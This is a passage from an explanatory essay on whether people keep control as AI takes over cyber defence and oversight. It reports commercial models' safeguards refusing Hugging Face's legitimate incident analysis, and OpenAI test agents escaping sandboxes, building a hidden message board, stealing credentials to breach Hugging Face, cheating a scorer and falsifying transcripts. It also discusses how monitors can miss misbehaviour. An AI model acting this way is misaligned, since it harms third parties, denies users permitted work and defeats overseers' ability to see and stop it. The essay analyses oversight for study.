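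Each customer has a delegate argue for her and keeps the right to instruct or dismiss it. Before relying on it, she would have to know that it was loyal. If the company that runs the fraud agent also supplies the delegates, they may give up too easily, and a customer who lost would have trouble telling whether her case was weak or her delegate hadn't tried hard enough. Wealthy customers might also buy better delegates.

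Delegates would give customers a voice, but the banks would still depend on the agent. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, and they warn that making it easier for people to influence institutions isn't enough by itself. A more direct democracy, for instance, might be more vulnerable to harmful cultural changes.

### Knowing what to ask for

Suppose the hospital's agent works perfectly and follows every instruction. After ten years, it proposes sharing patients' records with other hospitals so that it can recognise attacks sooner. The board can approve or reject the plan, but no member understands the network well enough to ask whether the agent could share only the attackers' addresses, so they approve it. Although the agent has always obeyed them, they can no longer think of options it doesn't suggest.

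Carlsmith writes that even when AI does broadly what people intend, relying on it can weaken their understanding of the world and make a later loss of control more likely. He calls this "harmful delegation". The pension saver has the same problem if she can move her money but can't tell whether her fund is doing badly.

A sufficiently well-aligned agent might suggest the better option itself. In the discussion under his post, Christiano says that an aligned AI should go by what people would want on reflection, since they may not be able to tell whether they are in control. But if a manager orders the agent to stop during an attack, it may conclude that she would want it to continue if she understood the situation. Christiano answers that people also want to be able to correct their AI, and that a well-calibrated AI would know this and usually judge correctly when to give way. However, people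 most need an off switch when the AI's judgement is wrong, and then they can't rely on that judgement to make the switch work.

The best reply is that AI can also teach. The agent could show the board the options it had rejected and the drawbacks of each, and a rival company's AI could look for options it had left out. Forethought's forecasting and fact-checking tools are meant to help people see what they are choosing. Bengio's system could show the intermediate claims behind a prediction. Kulveit and colleagues would consider requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable. Ministers already govern with advisers who know far more than they do, and a board with good AI advice might understand its network better than any hospital board does today.

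Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. To help answer this, researchers could randomly assign hospital boards to an AI that explains its advice, one that gives advice without explaining it, or no AI. After a year, they would give every board the same new problems and plant serious mistakes in some of the AIs' advice.

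If the explanations had improved understanding, the boards that received them would reject more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good. They would be better at predicting what the agent would do in situations they hadn't seen, and at writing instructions that changed its behaviour as intended. They would also do at least as well with the AI switched off as boards that never had one. Members' reports of feeling better informed wouldn't be enough evidence, because a persuasive AI could make them feel that way while they understood less.

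## Cyber defence: what happens when human review is the bottleneck

Supporters of automated defence say that people slow it down, and critics expect organisations to respond by removing them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in widely used software. It publishes totals for what the models have found and what people have done about it, which offer a chance to test both claims.

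Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave partner organisations access to Mythos Preview, the model that completed AISI's simulated attack, to let them search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic searches open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Outsiders can follow only the open-source work because, as Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026), the public figures leave out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

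### From a suspicion to a safer machine

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) explains who handles a finding before it protects anyone:

1. Claude produces a candidate, which is either a crash or a hypothesis that some piece of code is unsafe.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report.
3. The program's maintainers, the people who look after its code, receive the report privately. They decide whether it matters, then write a patch and release it.
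4. Companies that package the program add the patch to their own versions, and everyone who runs the program has to install the update.

Some findings skip the outside firms, because Anthropic also sends reports straight to maintainers.

Installing a fix can take weeks even when nobody doubts the finding. In 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system that could let an attacker take over some servers without logging in. The fix changed four lines of code, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Kernel developers released it in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for other organisations, were still working on their versions on 31 October. Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, counted about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection involved. He had already seen someone apparently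 scanning for the flaw.

Large companies are slower still. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat estimates that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability. Administrators worried about the Linux flaw could act without waiting for the patch, either by turning off the feature the flaw depended on or by using a firewall rule to block a type of traffic that hardly anyone needs.

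### A queue that only grows

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026) says that in six months the company's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. At that rate of about 1,000 a month, reviewing the remaining 23,000 or so would take about 23 months, even if Claude found nothing more.

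Claude did find more. By 2 November the total was 37,966, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376. The earliest full set of figures, from 22 May, appears in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and comparing the two dates gives a rough speed for each stage:

| Stage | Total on 22 May | Total on 2 November | Average increase per month |
|---|---|---|---|
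| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 2,770 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 830 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 650 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 | 100 |

Claude found more than three new candidates for every one the firms reviewed. The queue grew from about 21,100 to 31,600 over the period, and at these rates the firms would never clear it.

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", but judging by its own numbers, patching appears to be slower. If it hired enough firms to review all 31,600 waiting candidates immediately, and 94% were real, as among those reviewed so far, maintainers would get nearly 30,000 more reports. At 100 patches a month, they would need about 25 years to fix them all. This exaggerates the problem, since many of the findings would be duplicates or too trivial to fix, and maintainers who received more reports might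 patch more. Still, faster review would mostly shift the backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers.

The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Duplicates account for some of the difference. Anthropic says it also has many confirmed bugs that it has lacked the capacity to report.

### Two ways to count the fixes

How badly Glasswing is doing depends on whose count of patches is used. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking to be trusted instead of releasing details. In May, Anthropic had said it was probably missing some patches because maintainers don't always announce them. It also admitted publicly, including in SecurityWeek, that Mythos Preview was adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem".

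The most persistent critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities. He works from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists a digital fingerprint of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but anyone can check it against the details once Anthropic publishes them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes on 8 September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings, 7,349 of them in the ledger, and 217 fixes by the ledger's update of 2 November. Claude had found nearly 12,000 more candidates while the number of fixes rose by 15, which Garrity calls a "staggering failure".

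Cornelißen, who runs the German site KIberblick, accepts the individual figures but disputes how Garrity reads them. The 217 are the findings the ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 that maintainers have patched, including those 217. The dashboard's September figure was 421, as Garrity noted, so by that measure maintainers fixed 208 more in two months, not 15.

The larger number is probably closer to the truth. Garrity's own list of vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic in public records has 442 entries, which is hard to reconcile with only 217 fixes. But Anthropic is assessing its own work, and outsiders can't check findings whose details are still secret. Which count is right also matters less than it might seem, because even 629 is only 12% of the findings Anthropic has reported and less than 2% of its candidates.

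Garrity also worries that while findings sit in a queue, someone else will find the same bugs first. He thinks the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger show this happening, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Better evidence for his concern comes from September, when he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

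Both sides also cite the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, which was 94.2% in November. That figure covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms have reviewed, and it counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it is a poor measure of how many findings matter. Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more useful for that. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

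Finally, Garrity points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities on his list, and concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It may have, but the number would also be low if the project had succeeded, because maintainers patch flaws to stop attackers from using them.

### More people, or less work for them

If people can't keep up, organisations can add people, find fewer flaws or check less. Red Hat and IBM are adding people. TechTarget describes their Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers, as a clearinghouse. A company that finds a flaw in open-source software reports it to Lightwell, which develops a patch, distributes it to paying members and offers it to the software's maintainers.

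Those engineers would clear Anthropic's queue if each reviewed two of the waiting candidates. So the world has enough engineers, but too few people who know a particular program well enough to change it safely and have its maintainers' trust. Lightwell uses AI to sort the reports and to write and test the patches, but Hellekson wants people to take the patches to the maintainers. "That's not robot work," he says, because maintainers are already overwhelmed by patches from robots. If the maintainers still reject a patch, Lightwell will keep it available to its own members, so far mostly large banks, but everyone else would still have the flaw.

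Most of Anthropic's own support has been in AI credits rather than money. It gave $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations through Glasswing and later set up a fund with $35 million in credits for using Claude, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Maintainers can use credits to help draft patches, but can't use them to hire another maintainer.

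Anthropic said in May that several software maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches, as quoted on longform.social. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, went further and refused vulnerability reports for all of July. They rested, caught up on other work and had no emergency that they know of.

A pause like this is safe only if attackers don't find the same flaws in the meantime, which becomes less likely as more people get capable models. In October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel for ten days. Hackaday reports that it found 2,300 candidate bugs and produced 948 working exploits, each of which could give an ordinary account full control of a standard desktop system. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per exploit. Other contributors patched more than 100 bugs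 of the same type during those ten days. If Anthropic had stopped searching, OpenAI or anyone else with a good model and some money could still have found the flaws.

Anthropic is giving maintainers less time to fix serious flaws, although some wanted more. It currently waits 90 days after reporting a serious flaw before publishing the details, but from 1 January 2027 it will wait only 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues that the 90-day deadline assumed that fixes move at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug, and that neither is true any more.

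The second assumption does look outdated. The first is more doubtful, because Anthropic's own figures show maintainers fixing about 100 flaws a month. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave them 30 extra days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline. A shorter deadline may make maintainers deal with serious flaws sooner, but only if they put other work aside.

### Anthropic drops a check

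Anthropic chose to do less checking on most new findings. By 8 October it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports in bulk to maintainers who had asked to receive everything, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). That day it also launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a program at its maintainers' request and leaves them to decide which findings are real. By November, 63% of the reports that Anthropic counted had gone out without an outside firm's review.

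Maintainers agreed to this, and some had good reasons. They know their own code better than a security firm does, and a finding can't help them while it waits months for review. But somebody still had to do the work the firms had been doing, only later. In November, Anthropic announced that many findings it had already reported were duplicates of its other findings, and stopped counting them. The number of direct reports fell by more than 1,500, to 3,225. Roughly as many duplicates appeared in the ledger that autumn, so a good part of the unverified reports may have been duplicates.

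Removing people from the check before a report is sent is very different from removing them from the decision to change the software. Anthropic removed a paid reviewer and left the maintainer, who is often a volunteer, to both check the report and decide whether to change the software. This saved time for Anthropic but did not necessarily save time for anyone else.

### Forty-five reports in one email

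Curl's maintainers, who have to check such findings, first experienced this in May. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post by the curl maintainer Daniel Stenberg on daniel.haxx.se, describes a scan of 178,000 lines of code that produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of work, the maintainers were left with one, of low severity.

Curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October, and early on 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Four days later, VulnCheck reported that the maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 they had published so far, confirmed six as low severity and not yet judged nine. Stenberg gives the verdict on all 45 in daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

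| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug, no security risk worth the name | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The curl maintainers decided that 40 of the 45 reports did not describe vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as one. But 41 of the reports identified a real problem. Stenberg says that reports of invented bugs, once common, have practically stopped, and that the difficulty now is "high volume, high quality". AI models now find strange combinations of options that cause unexpected behaviour but that real users are unlikely to try.

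So a tool better at telling true reports from false ones would not have saved the maintainers much work. They needed somebody to judge whether a true report mattered, which depends on how people use curl. Stenberg adds that human reporters are also bad at judging this.

Curl's maintainers couldn't simply ignore the scanner either. On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher using it had reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years. In rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of somebody uploading a file to it. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours, brought their next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report and just inside Anthropic's future deadline. They can't give every finding that treatment, and after the 45 trivial ones Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the programme.

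Curl kept human judgement but gave up some secrecy. Maintainers normally keep a vulnerability private until they have a patch, so that attackers don't learn of it first. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. He accepts the risk because the maintainers are close to exhaustion and the serious flaws stay private.

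### Does anyone merge AI's patches unread?

So far, the most visible efforts have kept the maintainers' approval, though a critic would expect it to be dropped next. Curl's maintainers review the patches that come with Anthropic's reports. Lightwell has people take patches to maintainers, who decide whether to accept them. Anthropic also sells a scanner that drafts patches for a company's own code, and promises in *Claude Security* that "Nothing ships without your approval."

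Chainguard, a software security company, comes closer to doing without the maintainer. It looks after mature open-source programs that no longer have one, using automation and a small team to patch known vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, told TechTarget that this used to take armies of people. It isn't clear from his account how closely the team reads each patch. But these programs had no maintainer to displace, and without automation their users might get no patches at all.

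People can also keep formally approving changes while reviewing them less thoroughly, as when Sumner accepted a million lines of AI-written Rust that he could not have read in full. The one curl report that was completely wrong proposed replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report described. Merging that change unread would have made curl less safe, and a maintainer on the fortieth report of the week might do that.

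### What people handed over

People clearly limit this part of cyber defence, because AI finds flaws faster than they can check them, fix them or install the fixes. OpenAI's Linux run shows that turning flaws into working attacks is now cheap. Both findings support the premise that AI-enabled threats outpace human defenders, though mainly as a forecast. Garrity's list contains only two exploited flaws, which suggests that attackers are not yet exploiting the backlog on a large scale, unless they are using flaws that nobody has reported.

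The premise that defenders must therefore delegate judgement has weaker support. Even a 30-day deadline leaves time to read a patch. The problem is the number of patches, and extra people can help with that, though not with an intruder who moves on within seconds. Cornelißen's own, much smaller AI search has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and he says that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He attributes this to his team checking every finding before a maintainer sees it. He is advertising his service, and it is easier to be careful with 120 findings than with 38,000. But his result suggests that defenders can use AI to find flaws, keep the human checks and still get most of the flaws fixed, provided they report no more than people can handle.

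Anthropic has nevertheless left the initial severity rating of each finding to Claude, a judgement that is easy to overlook because it doesn't change any software. The outside firms prioritise findings of high or critical severity, and Claude's rating is the only one available until they review a finding. It therefore presumably strongly influences which candidates people review. With 31,600 in the queue and more arriving each month, a low rating may mean that nobody looks at a candidate at all. CrowdStrike's analysts depend in the same way on their software's ranking of millions of leads.

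Claude is known to rate flaws too highly, which wastes reviewers' time. It would be more dangerous if Claude rated a serious flaw as trivial, and the published figures can't show how often that happens because people mostly review what Claude rated highly. Anthropic could find out by having its firms review 300 candidates drawn at random from those Claude rated low, which would take about eleven days at their recent pace. If they found no serious flaws, Anthropic could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the low-rated candidates were serious. In a queue of this size, that could still leave up to about 300 serious flaws that nobody plans to review.

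## Oversight: what people still know when AI checks AI

Claude's severity ratings help determine which software flaws people look at. AI companies have a similar problem with their own agents, which do far more in a day than any staff could read, so they increasingly rely on AI monitors to watch them. Supporters say monitors alert people to things they would otherwise have missed. Critics expect people to end up knowing only what the monitors pass on.

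In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. OpenAI took more than a week to learn that the agents were its own, even though its staff had looked into alerts from its software.

### A break-in that OpenAI didn't recognise

The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet and from other agents. To find the limit of what the tested models could do, OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses on its public models.

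Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that a service supplying software to the sandboxes could also carry messages between them. They later used the same service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's systems, first using login details that users had left exposed online, and downloaded four private collections of code.

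METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they were trying to get a passing score.

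Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's side of the story, as OpenAI tells it, began much earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an alert about scanning inside the network, staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
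| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken over the software service, and they shut it down |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | A third alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach at Hugging Face |

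The connection was discovered almost by accident. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some because the attacker had used them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) names this as his favourite detail. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, and four since Hugging Face announced the breach.

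OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The first alert reached people two weeks before the break-in. They could have stopped the test, and they found that the agents were using the software service as a message board. But the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board, or understand why it mattered, when they dealt with the second alert. So this was partly an ordinary failure to pass on information within a company.

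Better AI oversight might still have helped. The tool that raised the first alert detected network traffic, which showed that something was scanning machines but not why. When METR later read the agents' written reasoning, it found agents joining the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Someone who had read that reasoning on 27 June would have had more reason to stop the test than someone who had seen only the network scan.

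### What AI did for the victim

Hugging Face relied on AI to detect and understand the attack. A language model sorts its security alerts, and a combination of signals from that system exposed the intruder, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). AI agents then went through a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done, which login details it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

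*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions in 6,280 groups. At one minute per action, one person would need 293 hours to read them, or more than seven working weeks. People at Hugging Face still had to close the flaws, rebuild the machines and tell the police, but the AI's analysis gave them a good idea of what had happened. This is the supporters' strongest case, because the AI gave people information in time to use it.

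Hugging Face was nearly unable to use AI for this work. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from one carrying out an attack. Hugging Face could continue only because it had another model to use. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, the open model that AISI had also tested, and ran it on their own machines.

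The people may have been slower than the software. The attack went on over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day, presumably because that didn't happen on the Saturday.

### From an agent's action to a person

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident while it tightened controls. It also began to expand its monitoring of agents' reasoning, which had concentrated on AI coding assistants inside the company and paid less attention to research tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools, meaning that it can do things like run programs or search the web. Information passes through four layers before a person can act on it:

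1. **The model** works on its task and writes out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought.
2. **The monitor**, another AI system, reads that reasoning along with the actions and looks for signs of trouble such as deception, cheating or sabotage.
3. **The alert** goes to security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes after the monitor finds something. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour.
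4. **The human reviewer** investigates and can end the experiment.

Monitors read the reasoning because it can expose misbehaviour far better than actions and answers alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). But people can still lose information at every layer. A monitor may not cover a particular test, judge a dangerous action harmless, or send a correct alert to someone who doesn't see why it matters. On 27 June, the information reached the fourth layer, but the test continued.

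For that reason, the most important change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a page that it is a false alarm. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed one to stop it. A reason to continue is much harder to give when agents that should be working alone are leaving each other messages.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. This is delegated judgement, but a mistake would usually lose no more than an experiment, while a mistake by the hospital's agent could delay a blood result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now also monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, for outside users. The harm from a mistake there falls somewhere in between, since stopping an agent halfway through a company's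 payroll could leave half the staff unpaid.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. An earlier page would also have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did in June.

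The company has also used the same kind of reading on millions of earlier runs, and found that some forms of cheating had become more common during training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it into its answer and earned a reward, so the training reinforced the cheating. Nobody noticed at the time. Without AI, these runs would probably have gone unread, because no staff could read millions of them. Here, at least, monitoring hasn't replaced human readers.

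Developers report limits to monitoring. OpenAI, for example, says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well behave better, as OpenAI's other tests suggest, but it could also have received fewer flags because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

### Ten times the work, the same staff

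OpenAI's targets cover how quickly a person hears about an alert. They don't cover how many alerts each person has to handle, and that could matter just as much. The share of activity that a person reads is:

**human share = (reviewers × cases each can read) ÷ total activity**

Suppose an AI company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day. The monitor flags 1% of them, and five reviewers read 20 flagged tasks each, which gives them 24 minutes per task in an eight-hour day. Then the agents' work grows tenfold and the company hires nobody:

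| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Tasks the monitor flags | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flagged tasks a person reads | 100 | 100 |
| Share of flagged tasks a person reads | 100% | 10% |
| Share of all tasks a person reads | 1% | 0.1% |

If the reviewers tried to read everything, they would have 2.4 minutes for each task and would soon be rushing their approvals like the hospital's analysts, who approved isolations in four seconds. More likely, the company would have the monitor rank the flags and give the reviewers the top 100.

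Suppose that one flagged task in 50 is serious. Before the growth, there were two serious tasks a day, and people read both. Afterwards there are 20. If the monitor ranks 16 of them in the top 100, which people read, they see eight times as many serious cases as before. Supporters would point to that gain. But people also miss four flagged serious cases a day, when they used to miss none, and they don't know which four because they rely on the monitor's ranking to decide what to read. Critics could reasonably call that a loss of control, even though the reviewers are better informed than before.

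AI laboratories could see similar growth. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company accepted in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the second relies on ratings made by its models. Neither figure measures how much of the work people read. Engineers may know Claude's code well if they study every line, but they know little beyond the test results if they accept it because it passed.

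People can keep some independent knowledge by reading a random sample, as Anthropic could with the findings that Claude rated low. If people check 300 randomly chosen tasks and find no serious problems, that supports the conclusion that fewer than 1% of tasks have one, whether the agents complete 10,000 tasks a day or 100,000. People can therefore check a much smaller share of the work and still know roughly how common a problem is, but they lose the ability to catch each case much sooner. At 100,000 tasks a day, a rate below 1% could still mean nearly 1,000 serious problems a day.

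Reading a random sample of the agents' transcripts, which record everything an agent wrote and did, might have exposed the message board at OpenAI. METR says the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, the 1,200 on the board made up 2.4% of them, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 91% chance of including at least one from an agent on the board. But someone would still have had to read the sample, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. One million tokens is about 750,000 words of English, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so 100 transcripts of that length would take 5,000 hours.

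### Investigators with too much to read

The people who investigated the attack had the same trouble. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices at the company's invitation. They received about 1,300 transcripts. Even if each contained only a million tokens, one person working full time would have needed about 31 years to read them all.

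So METR had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. They searched for patterns and picked out passages for people to inspect. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators often found hard to follow and could only partly check.

Some of the mistakes took a while to find. One agent left out a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More subtly, the agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an attacker used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The agent summarising the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case,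 it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

METR saw no sign that its agents were lying but isn't confident it would have noticed. It thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. It also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

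How much people learned depends on the kind of claim. The figure of about 1,200 agents is fairly solid, since a simple text search for the message board found 1,196 transcripts and anyone with access could repeat it. The investigators also tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts, many of them incomplete, captured only a little over 90% of it. Claims about what the agents were thinking are less certain, because they rest on passages that an AI chose and summarised. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

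Carlsmith hopes that AI could do safety research while people evaluate it. In METR's safety research, AI did most of the reading, and evaluating its work was the hard part. People could check a count far more easily than a judgement about whether an agent meant to deceive.

### Outsiders in the building

The public learned things from the inquiry that it wouldn't have learned from OpenAI alone. OpenAI describes agents that went looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

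To prevent cheating, a company can hide the answers better if agents are looking for them. But this won't remove the motive if agents are trying to understand the scorer. In that case, it may do more good to drop the impossible tasks that led so many of them to cheat.

The outsiders also improved the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and supplied the larger set after they pointed out the limits of this selection. But OpenAI decided which dates the inquiry covered and could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without being noted in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits it worried that a report companies disliked might discourage them from inviting investigators in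 future, and that this worry affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

The inquiry's scope did not include checking OpenAI's remedies, so METR offers no evidence for the claim that the new monitors would have raised the alarm a day early.

METR has since called for deeper investigations, according to The Decoder. Independent researchers would try to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower one.

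Outside evaluators could also be there before anything goes wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June could have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone had a message board. The staff on call had probably seen many strange things in tests and had a test to finish, whereas an evaluator would have had no stake in finishing it. But evaluators can't read everything either. They would need to choose their own samples, because otherwise they would know only what the company's monitors flagged, and they would need somebody senior to tell about any problems they found.

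### Writing the argument down

Companies can also use a safety case to set out in advance why they think their oversight is good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies became interested in them.

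A safety case for OpenAI's monitoring might claim that people can stop an agent before it does serious harm. To support that, the company would have to show that:

- the monitor covers every agent that can use tools
- it flags nearly all dangerous behaviour
- staff pause the agent within an hour, allowing 30 minutes for the alert and 30 for the investigation
- an agent can't do serious harm in that hour.

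A person can dispute each of these without reading a million transcripts. The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence on the last. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. They posted stolen login details on their message board 26 minutes later and first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07. If the monitor had flagged the first theft, a pause an hour later would have come too late to protect those login details, but more than ten hours before the agents ran commands. To protect the login details too, the monitor would have had to flag the preparations for the theft.

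A reviewer could therefore ask for evidence that the monitor flags preparations, and the company could test this on past runs where it already knew what the agents had done. If the monitor missed some, people would find out before relying on it. This kind of knowledge doesn't shrink as the agents do more work, although someone has to repeat the tests whenever the model or the monitor changes.

The timing of a company's safety case matters a lot. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack, so a rule that required a safety case only before release would not have covered that model.

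## Crisis response: whether emergency authority returns to people

OpenAI can let software end a test when nobody responds to an alert, because staff can run the test again. A missile strike on the wrong aircraft can't be undone, yet air defence is also where people have the least time to decide. Governments and companies therefore give machines authority in emergencies on the understanding that people will take it back afterwards, though critics of automated defence doubt that this will happen.

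Two older cases give some evidence, because enough time has passed to see what happened to the emergency authority given to machines. In 2003, an American air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft, and on 6 May 2010, an automatic halt stopped trading during a stock market crash. Both systems used rules that engineers had written, not modern AI, but the people around them faced the same choice about when to let a machine act.

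### A mode meant for nuclear war

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop".

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are far more likely. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

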